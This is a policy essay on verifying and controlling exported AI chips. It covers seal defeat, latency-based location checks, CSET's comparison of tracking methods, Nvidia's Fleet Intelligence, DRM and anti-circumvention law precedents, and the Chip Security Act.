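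Seals are easier to defeat than they look. Defeating a seal means getting past it and leaving it, or a replacement, in a state that an inspector would accept. Roger Johnston led a group that tested seals for years, first at Los Alamos National Laboratory and later at Argonne National Laboratory. In the late 1990s the group reported that it had learned to defeat all 94 types it had studied. The total later reached 244, including some types used in nuclear safeguards, and one practiced person typically needed less than two minutes for each.

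Those times leave out the preparation, and the attackers were specialists. Johnston also put much of the blame on how people used the seals. An inspector who only checks that a seal is still there will miss an attack that an inspector who knows what to look for would catch, so Johnston wanted inspectors to see attacked seals and practice on them.

Johnston also proposed an "anti-evidence" seal. An ordinary seal has to record a break-in, so the attacker tries to erase or hide the record. An anti-evidence seal holds a secret from the start and erases it when someone breaks in, so the attacker would have to restore a secret that no longer exists. The FlexHEG enclosure works the same way by erasing the chip's signing key. Even if the chip could still compute, it would no longer be able to prove its identity.

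The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, relies heavily on seals but always combines them with other checks. The agency recorded the unique marks inside each of its traditional metal seals before use. Inspectors later replaced the seal and sent the old one to headquarters, where staff compared its marks with the record. Inspectors also install cameras, audit the plant's nuclear material records and measure samples of the material, so someone who defeated a seal would still have to explain why material was missing.

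The agency also sets targets for how much it must be able to detect, and how soon. For plutonium, the amount is 8 kilograms, roughly what a first bomb would need. If the plutonium is already separated from spent fuel, the agency aims to detect a loss within a month, because it could quickly be made into a weapon. For AI chips, the equivalent amount might be the 10,000 chips that Petrie wants licensing to stop, and the equivalent time would be the length of a large training run. A yearly inspection could easily come after a three-month run had finished.

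Ansari's tamper-evident standard for AI hardware follows the IAEA's model and shares its weakness, because evidence of tampering does not stop a government that no longer cares about being caught. In December 2002 North Korea removed the agency's seals from its Yongbyon nuclear site, disabled the cameras and ordered the inspectors out. The agency knew at once, but North Korea still tested a nuclear weapon less than four years later.

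### Turning a delay into a distance

Location checks are meant to detect a different kind of misuse, moving a chip to a forbidden country. Servers known as landmarks time the chip's signed replies. Because no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby.

Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* uses the example of a chip that is supposed to be in Malaysia. Suppose a landmark in Singapore sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it and sends it back, and the reply arrives 4 milliseconds after the landmark sent the number. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so they cover at most 800 kilometers in that time. The signal travels both ways, so the chip is at most 400 kilometers from the landmark.

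Kuala Lumpur is about 300 kilometers from Singapore, so the reply fits the owner's account. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometers away, and a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. Even if the signal had traveled at the full speed of light, 300 kilometers per millisecond, the chip could be no more than 600 kilometers away. The 4 milliseconds also include the time it took to sign, so the chip must be closer than that.

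A slow reply reveals much less about a chip's location. If the same chip took 30 milliseconds to reply, it could be anywhere within 3,000 kilometers, an area that contains both Kuala Lumpur and Shenzhen. Replies can be slow because cables rarely run in straight lines and busy equipment adds delay. An owner can also delay a reply on purpose, but cannot make it travel faster than light. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* points out that deliberate delays produce a suspiciously large area. An honest owner therefore has a reason to make sure the chip replies quickly.

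Replies to several landmarks narrow the area further, because the chip must lie within range of all of them. An uncertainty of 0.1 milliseconds in the round-trip time shifts the limit by 10 kilometers. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) put the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). This is enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not two neighboring data centers.

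The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, preferred the method in its *Location Verification for AI Chips* because satellite positioning is easier to falsify, though much more precise.

An attacker who extracted a chip's key could fake its replies, so *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel) proposes identifying each GPU by characteristics of its hardware instead. The prototype recognized GPUs it had seen before with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small tests, and a working system would have to distinguish hundreds of thousands of chips as they age. *Measurement Research Could Help Devices Tell You If They've Been Tampered With* (Horansky, 2026) describes related work at NIST on fingerprinting devices by their radio-frequency behavior, which could help buyers spot substandard ones.

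### CSET's comparison of ways to find a chip

The most thorough assessment of these checks is CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026), by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen. It compares five kinds of method: site visits by an inspector, inspection of chips the owner mails in, inspection by video, inventory software used by the owner, and geolocation. Geolocation includes satellite positioning, clues from the networks a chip connects to, and timed replies like those in the Malaysian example.

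CSET judged each method by whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and timed replies met all four criteria. Feldgoise explained to Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, that the rest fell short on security, and some also on verifiability or accuracy. This standard is demanding but reasonable, because smugglers would choose whichever permitted method was easiest to fool.

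The researchers compared the cost and the number of diverted chips found for the two methods that passed, using more than 10 million simulated scenarios. Inspections never found more chips per dollar than timed replies. The result is strong, although scenarios built on the same model could share a mistaken assumption. The comparison also counts a chip found by either method equally, even though a timed reply only gives investigators a reason to look, while an inspector who finds an empty rack has much better evidence.

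The total cost is less settled. CSET calls it "feasible but non-trivial". IAPS estimated in 2024 that a system based on software alone would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years, about what two smuggled B300s would cost at the highest asking price. The estimates may differ largely because they cover different things. A few dozen servers are cheap, but somebody also has to keep a list of every chip, follow up on failures and send inspectors abroad.

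CSET expects two benefits: leads for investigators and extra costs for smugglers. Feldgoise told Tavenner that the added cost would deter some smuggling but that nobody can know how much. The researchers also believe people have paid too little attention to the drawbacks.

The most serious drawback is that a location does not identify a user. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore, which might serve an American company or belong to a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. It would pass a location check in either case. So would chips that Chinese companies rent in Malaysia. The US government now restricts such rentals by asking who the customer is.

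IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* notes that timed replies also reveal little before a chip is installed, because chips in transit or in a warehouse are switched off. American authorities have used a simpler method for that stage. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) quotes a Reuters report that officials had hidden tracking devices in shipments they considered likely to reach China. The devices need no cooperation from the chip, and a smuggler cannot easily tell which shipments contain one, but officials have to guess which shipments to watch.

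CSET's main recommendation is to combine timed replies with physical inspections that follow up the leads. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is a precedent from arms control. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) explains that it would allow on-site inspections to investigate events detected by remote sensors, although the treaty is not on track to enter into force.

The researchers would initially let companies use any method that met the criteria. After a testing period, BIS could require the best one or keep letting companies choose. The researchers would also make a single body responsible for knowing where each chip ought to be, even after several resales. That body could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party. Without it, each reseller could honestly report that it had passed the chip on, and nobody would be responsible for noticing that the records had stopped.

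CSET would have an independent operator, certified by BIS, run the landmark servers and receive the reports, because a company that did both would have a conflict of interest. Under the Chip Security Act, companies would instead keep the location data and notify the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, presents this as an advantage. This arrangement protects customers' privacy better, but it lets the company that sold the chips make the first judgment about a suspicious customer.

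### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia already runs a free service, Fleet Intelligence, that could do part of the work of detecting misuse. It helps owners keep track of their data-center GPUs. It was optional when Tom's Hardware first described it in *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs*.

The owner installs a small program on each server. According to Nvidia's announcement, the program collects data including power use, temperature, how busy each GPU is, memory errors, and the condition of the links between GPUs. It also records whether the drivers and firmware match across the owner's machines. The program is read-only, so it cannot change settings or slow a chip down, and Nvidia has published its source code so that customers can see what it sends.

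The service also checks each GPU's attestation daily, or whenever the owner asks, and returns a pass or a fail. Only the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations support this check. Dealers in China are still selling chips from the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200. Those chips can report their temperature but cannot prove their identity through the service.

The location tracking is less well documented. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that it uses server data and the server's communication delay, which would make it a form of the timed reply. Voltgrid News adds that a well-resourced adversary could make a chip appear to be in a permitted place.

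On November 30, Nvidia announced that it will require "neoclouds" outside the United States to use this tool. These are companies whose main business is renting out GPUs, so the requirement does not cover every foreign cloud provider. According to *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026), BIS will use the records in its audits, and Nvidia will keep visiting customers' sites after delivery. Nvidia did not give a start date, a list of chips or a penalty for refusing.

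Fleet Intelligence covered just over 100,000 GPUs at the time of the announcement. Megaspeed, the Singaporean company that rented chips to Chinese customers, had imported more than that by itself. The tool would have shown that most of Megaspeed's chips were where they belonged. It would also have given Nvidia a place to start looking for the 50,000 it could not find for a time, if Megaspeed had left the program running.

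Nvidia can enforce the requirement mainly because neoclouds want more chips. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, interviewed Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an Illinois company with customers in Malaysia. If promising to use the tool would help get sales approved, Rudometkin said, "by all means, we're going to do it." Players who wanted to stay on Microsoft's network had a similar reason not to modify their consoles. Smugglers who never expect to deal with Nvidia again have no such reason to comply.

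### When a chip stops replying

The simplest way to escape a location check is to stop responding to it. A chip that stops responding could be in China, but it could also be broken, switched off, in storage, or cut off by a network fault. GPUs fail often enough that Meta's engineers dealt with several interruptions a day while training Llama 3.

As an invented example, suppose smugglers take 1% of 10,000 chips in a year and all of those go silent, while 5% of the remaining chips go silent for a month for ordinary reasons. Of the 595 silent chips, 100 would be smuggled, or about one in six. Silence would be far too weak as evidence to justify a penalty, but it would guide an inspector much better than choosing chips at random, when only one in a hundred would be smuggled.

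Lost contact is more informative when it affects many chips at once. If 500 chips belonging to one customer stop reporting in the same week, separate hardware faults cannot explain it. Someone who visits the building can easily tell which of the remaining explanations is right, such as a power failure, a bankruptcy, a move or a theft.

Regulators could also require owners to explain why a chip has gone offline. A rule might give the owner 30 days to bring the chip back online or show the broken unit to an inspector, and treat failure to do either as a violation. The inspector would no longer have to prove that the chip was in China. However, the rule would also burden honest owners. At the 5% rate, a company with 100,000 chips would have to account for 5,000 of them.

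Inspections have to be hard to prepare for. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the bill mentions "periodic" audits without requiring them to be random or at short notice, so a company could move whatever it wanted to hide before the inspectors came. BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* says that companies can also pass inspections with replica servers that do not work. An inspector who had a sample of chips sign a fresh random number would detect any replicas in the sample, because they would have no key. The sample can be small. If a tenth of the chips at a site were missing or fake, checking 30 chosen at random would reveal at least one about 96% of the time.

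Under compute licensing, a chip that stopped contacting the authorizer should stop working when its allowance ran out, so a chip that kept running without renewals would suggest tampering. Even if attackers had secretly broken the license check, the authorizer might notice that a group of chips had stopped requesting renewals while their data center kept drawing the same amount of electricity. This would probably expose only careless owners, and only where somebody could read the electricity meter.

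With a location check alone, a chip that stops responding keeps computing. If it is already in China, American inspectors are unlikely to reach it, and its failure to respond is useful mainly as a lead to the company that last reported having it. Feldgoise similarly told Tavenner that export enforcement generally aims to find and disrupt large smuggling rings to reduce future diversion, since preventing all smuggling is impossible.

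## Who builds the lock, who pays for it and what the law adds

Someone has to test and correct a lock or location check, and follow up on suspicious results, for years after the sale. For AI chips, only the chipmaker can do most of this work. But if the protection fails and a rival state gets the computing power it wants, most of the harm falls on people other than the chipmaker.

In his 2001 paper *Why Information Security Is Hard*, Ross Anderson argued that divided responsibility of this kind is a common cause of security failures, because protection tends to fail when the people who could maintain it do not bear the loss. One of his examples was fraud at cash machines. If an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain the customer usually had to prove the bank was wrong, which was almost impossible. British banks grew careless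 and suffered more fraud than American banks, although they spent more on security.

### Locks for someone else's benefit

DVD region codes are an example of a lock built by companies that had no stake in it. The film studios divided the world into regions so they could release films at different times and prices, and a player was supposed to refuse discs from other regions. But other companies made the players, and they lost nothing when a British customer watched an American disc. A player that accepted every disc was easier to sell. Many players sold in Europe had a hidden setting that turned the check off, and shops advertised them as "multi-region". From 2000 some studios put an extra check on the discs, which annoyed customers but did not end the trade.

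Console makers take much better care of their locks because they make their money on games and lose some of it whenever a game is copied. Microsoft paid for a custom processor after the first Xbox's protection failed, and Nintendo was selling corrected Switches within months of the flaw becoming public. IBM has the same motive because it collects the fees for the mainframe capacity it unlocks. The same motive did not stop Sony from signing its PlayStation 3 software incorrectly.

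A company that builds a lock for others may also use it to its own advantage. Anderson writes in *Copyright and DRM* that the film and music companies forced DRM on the computer industry, and that power in the music business then passed from record companies such as EMI to companies such as Apple and Spotify. Apple's lock on songs from its iTunes store tied customers to Apple's players, and the record companies began abandoning it in 2007. Printer makers have used similar locks against refilled cartridges. A chipmaker that issued compute licenses could likewise favor customers who bought its other products, which is another reason to have someone else issue them, as Petrie suggests.

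### What anti-circumvention law did

Many companies have preferred to rely on the law. When IBM began selling software separately from hardware in 1969, it decided against technical copy protection, which it thought would burden customers without stopping clever thieves.

Section 1201 of the US Copyright Act, which Congress added in 1998 through the DMCA, gives legal protection to technical locks. It forbids bypassing a measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, and making or selling tools to do so. A person who deliberately does either for money faces up to five years in prison for a first offense. European countries adopted similar rules.

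The law rarely prevented the first break. Attackers defeated CSS, HDCP, AACS, BD+ and all three Xbox designs after Congress had passed it. Some lived outside the United States, and many were hobbyists who didn't want money and could publish anonymously.

The law was more effective against companies that openly sold tools for breaking copy protection. 321 Studios, a Missouri company, sold DVD-copying programs through ordinary shops until a federal court ruled against it in February 2004. It closed that August. People could still find free copying programs on the internet, but they had to look for them.

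The best-known criminal case concerned Team Xecuter, a group that sold devices and software for playing copied games on several consoles, above all the Nintendo Switch. Researchers and hobbyists had already published the Switch's flaw, and Team Xecuter sold products that exploited it. In October 2020 American prosecutors announced charges against Gary Bowser, a Canadian living in the Dominican Republic, Max Louarn, a French citizen, and Yuanning Chen of Shenzhen, China. Bowser pleaded guilty, agreed to pay Nintendo $4.5 million and was sentenced in February 2022 to 40 months in prison. Neither of the others had stood trial by then. The group's products disappeared from sale, though unbranded copies made in China later appeared online.

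Even a partial limit on sales can matter a lot when a break is expensive to find, because it keeps the finder from spreading the cost over many customers. In the earlier example of a $100 million class break, a laboratory with 200 chips would pay $500,500 per chip if it had to find the flaw alone, compared with $10,500 if fifty such laboratories could buy the method openly.

Section 1201 may not cover a compute license, because it protects access to copyrighted works and the license controls the use of a chip. In 2004 a federal appeals court rejected Lexmark's attempt to use the law against a company whose chips let other firms' toner cartridges work in Lexmark printers. The court reasoned partly that Lexmark's lock did not control access to its printer program, since anyone who bought a printer could read the program. A chipmaker could argue that its firmware is a copyrighted work and that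 the license controls access to it, but a court might find that the license controls the chip's arithmetic instead. Export control law is a better fit. Its criminal penalties reach 20 years in prison, and lawmakers could make tampering with a license a specific offense.

### When the attacker's government approves

The law's effect on an attacker depends heavily on the country they work from. SlySoft, which sold software that removed BD+, operated from Antigua until February 2016, eight years after its product first removed the protection from most titles. By then an Antiguan court had fined its owner, and a successor was soon selling the same software. Antigua probably had little reason to act quickly for Hollywood. In 2007, in a dispute over online gambling, a World Trade Organization arbitrator had authorized it to withhold up to $21 million a year in protection for American intellectual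 property.

A Chinese company that unlocked AI chips would be safer still, because its government opposes the export controls. The company could advertise, hire engineers openly and sign contracts with its customers, so the law would not keep its market small.

American law would still affect people who need something from the United States or its partners. An engineer might not be able to travel safely to a country that would hand him over, as the Dominican Republic did with Bowser. A Malaysian cloud company could lose its supply of new chips, and a European firm that sold laboratory equipment to the unlockers could face prosecution. These threats make an attack slower and more expensive, but they are much less effective against a state laboratory that buys its equipment at home.

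### What locks cost lawful users

In 2005 the record company Sony BMG sold music CDs that installed copy protection on customers' Windows computers. The program, from the British company First 4 Internet, hid itself with a rootkit, a technique intruders use to hide malicious software. Other people's malicious programs could then use it to hide, and some soon did. The programmer Mark Russinovich published his discovery on October 31. Sony BMG recalled the discs in November, but its first removal tool opened another security hole.

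J. Alex Halderman, a graduate student at Princeton, had found security problems in the CD software earlier but spent several weeks consulting lawyers about the DMCA before publishing. The DMCA, which protected the software, thus delayed a warning to the people the software was harming. Designers of a compute license would need to protect friendly researchers explicitly so that those researchers can find flaws before a hostile state does.

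Customers can also lose what they bought when the seller stops running its license server. In April 2008 Microsoft told customers of its closed MSN Music store that it would stop issuing the keys they needed to play their songs on a new computer. After complaints, it kept issuing them until the end of 2011. When Microsoft closed its ebook store in 2019, customers could no longer open the books they had bought, and Microsoft refunded them. It could afford to because ebooks are cheap, but refunding the owner of 100,000 AI chips at $30,000 each would cost $3 billion.

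Deliberate misuse has happened too. *Copyright and DRM* describes a software company in Scunthorpe, England, whose customers had to enter unlock codes regularly or lose access to their data. A director withheld a code to force payment of a disputed invoice and was convicted in 1993 under Britain's Computer Misuse Act. An expiring compute license would work in much the same way, and a government that controlled the licenses would be harder to prosecute than a company director.

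Buyers of AI chips fear that someone could seize or misuse an off-switch. Offline licensing reduces part of this risk because the authorizer sends no "off" command that a thief could imitate. A thief with the signing key could keep running chips that ought to stop, but could not shut down other people's chips. However, an attacker who disabled the authorizer's computers, or a government that ordered it to refuse licenses, could still halt every chip as its allowance ran out.

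Requiring several regulators to sign each license protects against stolen keys but makes a shutdown easier. If *n* regulators take part and *k* must sign, a thief needs *k* keys to write a license, but only *n* − *k* + 1 regulators need to refuse to block one. With nine regulators and six required signatures, a thief needs six keys, while any four regulators can stop every chip in the scheme by refusing to sign.

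Foreign governments have reason to worry about who those regulators would be. In *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*, Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio (2024) cite a French government commission's complaint that an American executive order on AI reinforced American dominance. They also expect companies to resist on-chip checks, as Apple resisted the FBI in 2016, even when the checks reveal nothing private.

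### Nvidia, its buyers and two governments

Fear of an off-switch affected Nvidia's business before anyone had built one. On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a weakened chip that the United States had just agreed to let it sell in China again. The regulator pointed to American lawmakers' calls for tracking features. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors, but Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying the H20. According to press reports in August, Nvidia asked suppliers to pause work on it.

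On August 5 Nvidia published a statement titled "No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware." by its chief security officer, David Reber. Reber argued that a permanent control built into a chip would be a gift to hackers, and compared the idea to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s device that encrypted phone calls but let the US government decrypt them. In 1994 Matt Blaze, an AT&T researcher, showed that users could keep the encryption but block the government's access. The government abandoned the program after strong opposition.

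Clipper is a good reason to be wary of mandatory controls that few customers want, but Nvidia's argument is weaker than it seems. Its chips already have a single point of control, because anyone who stole the key Nvidia uses to sign firmware could write an update that disabled them. A compute license would add to the risk, since a chip's owner can decline an update but could not do without the next license.

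Nvidia also has a commercial reason to oppose a lock, because it gets paid for a chip even if the buyer is a smuggler. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, as saying that companies "turn a blind eye" to smuggling because "it's profitable". The same page estimates that smugglers took 140,000 chips, worth $5 billion to $7 billion, into China in 2024. That value equals about 4% to 5% of Nvidia's revenue of $130.5 billion in the year to January 2025.

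That percentage probably overstates what Nvidia gained. When Nvidia can sell every chip its suppliers make, a sale to a smuggler mostly replaces a sale to a lawful customer.

The longer-term benefit is harder to measure. *Copyright and DRM* quotes Bill Gates's 1998 remark that if people in China were going to steal software, "we want them to steal ours", because they would get used to it and pay later. The same reasoning applies to chips, since Chinese engineers who train models on smuggled Nvidia hardware keep learning Nvidia's software instead of Huawei's.

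Nvidia rejects the suggestion that it tolerates smuggling. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3 that he believed the company had not sold restricted chips to any customer it thought was diverting them to China (Huang 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). He acknowledged at the hearing that smuggling was happening (Mollman 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

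The industry's public and private positions on tracking also seem to differ. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking rules in the Chip Security Act "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the bill, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had said of the same measures, "yeah, of course we can do this," according to Newsroom America. The representatives put nothing in writing and Nvidia did not respond to a request for comment, so Foster is the only source for this account. It is believable because the Action Fund quotes Nvidia as calling software-based location checks "technically feasible to develop."

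Both positions could be sincere, since a method that works on a few thousand chips may still fail on a million. Nvidia's later behavior suggests that cost and customer relations mattered more than feasibility. On November 30, with hearings in Congress about to begin, it made its Fleet Intelligence tool mandatory for some foreign cloud companies. It also said it would support congressional efforts to limit chip transfers, according to Al Jazeera's *Nvidia touts new export control as Huang readies for US Congress hearings* (2026). By then doing little had become much riskier politically, which is the kind of change in incentives that Anderson argues is needed.

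### The Chip Security Act

Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. Rehman quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. Within a year of the bill becoming law, the Commerce Department would have to require exported AI chips to have a "chip security mechanism" that can show whether anyone has diverted them to a forbidden destination.

Despite its name, the mechanism does not have to be in the chip. Commerce could accept periodic inspections at the customer's site, timed replies to a trusted server, or a certificate from an American company that keeps continuous control of the chips. Commerce would also have to write a rule requiring reports to BIS whenever a mechanism could not confirm that a chip was where it should be. The rule would have to allow reasonable time for repairs, and the reports would have to cover evidence of tampering.

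The July 2025 draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* states that nothing in the bill directs the Commerce Department to require a mechanism that could hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism." Geofencing would make a chip stop working outside a permitted area. The draft also rules out a mandate for location checks built into the hardware. It appears to delete earlier wording that would have had the department study ways to modify the functions of illegally acquired chips, which comes close to a compute license.

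The Action Fund overstates the bill when it describes it as prohibiting kill switches. The clause limits only what this bill orders, so a chipmaker could still add a kill switch voluntarily, and Congress could still require one in another law.

Under the draft, a chipmaker that invested in security might gain sales, because Commerce could process export licenses faster for chips with better security and would recommend whether to relax controls on countries that receive them. Commerce could also waive the requirements if foreign chips were undermining the bill's goals. The draft provides no money for chipmakers or owners, who would have to absorb the costs or pass them on.

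Under the March 2026 text, Commerce would have two years to assess stronger mechanisms and two more to decide whether to require them. If the bill became law in December 2026, the basic requirement would be due by December 2027, but any stronger one might not arrive until the end of 2030.

Its best chance of passing is as part of the annual defense bill, the National Defense Authorization Act, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In July 2026 senior senators agreed to add it to the Senate's version along with two other bills on chips and chipmaking equipment, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Jim Banks's office. Beijing denounced the plan as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

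Support grew in November after reports of Huang's relationship with a former Megaspeed executive whom American officials reportedly suspected of ties to Chinese intelligence. Huang told the Senate that he and the executive had never shared confidential information and that he had not believed the executive was a spy. On December 3 Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the chip measures (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include all three bills and needed only Scott's approval.

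The House text of the defense bill is dated December 8. The Russian state news agency RIA Novosti (2026) reported the next day that the bill would cap shipments of certain chips to China and Macau at half the volume shipped to users in the United States, and would bar licenses for the most advanced chips. Its report does not mention the Chip Security Act, so the evidence that the Act is included is the agreement Faisal described. The bill still needed votes in both chambers and the president's signature.

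According to Newsroom America, Foster plans to go further with a 2027 bill that would require a license to operate advanced GPUs. The system would verify the license before a chip could connect. Nvidia would have to build this compute license while telling its foreign customers that its chips have no kill switch.
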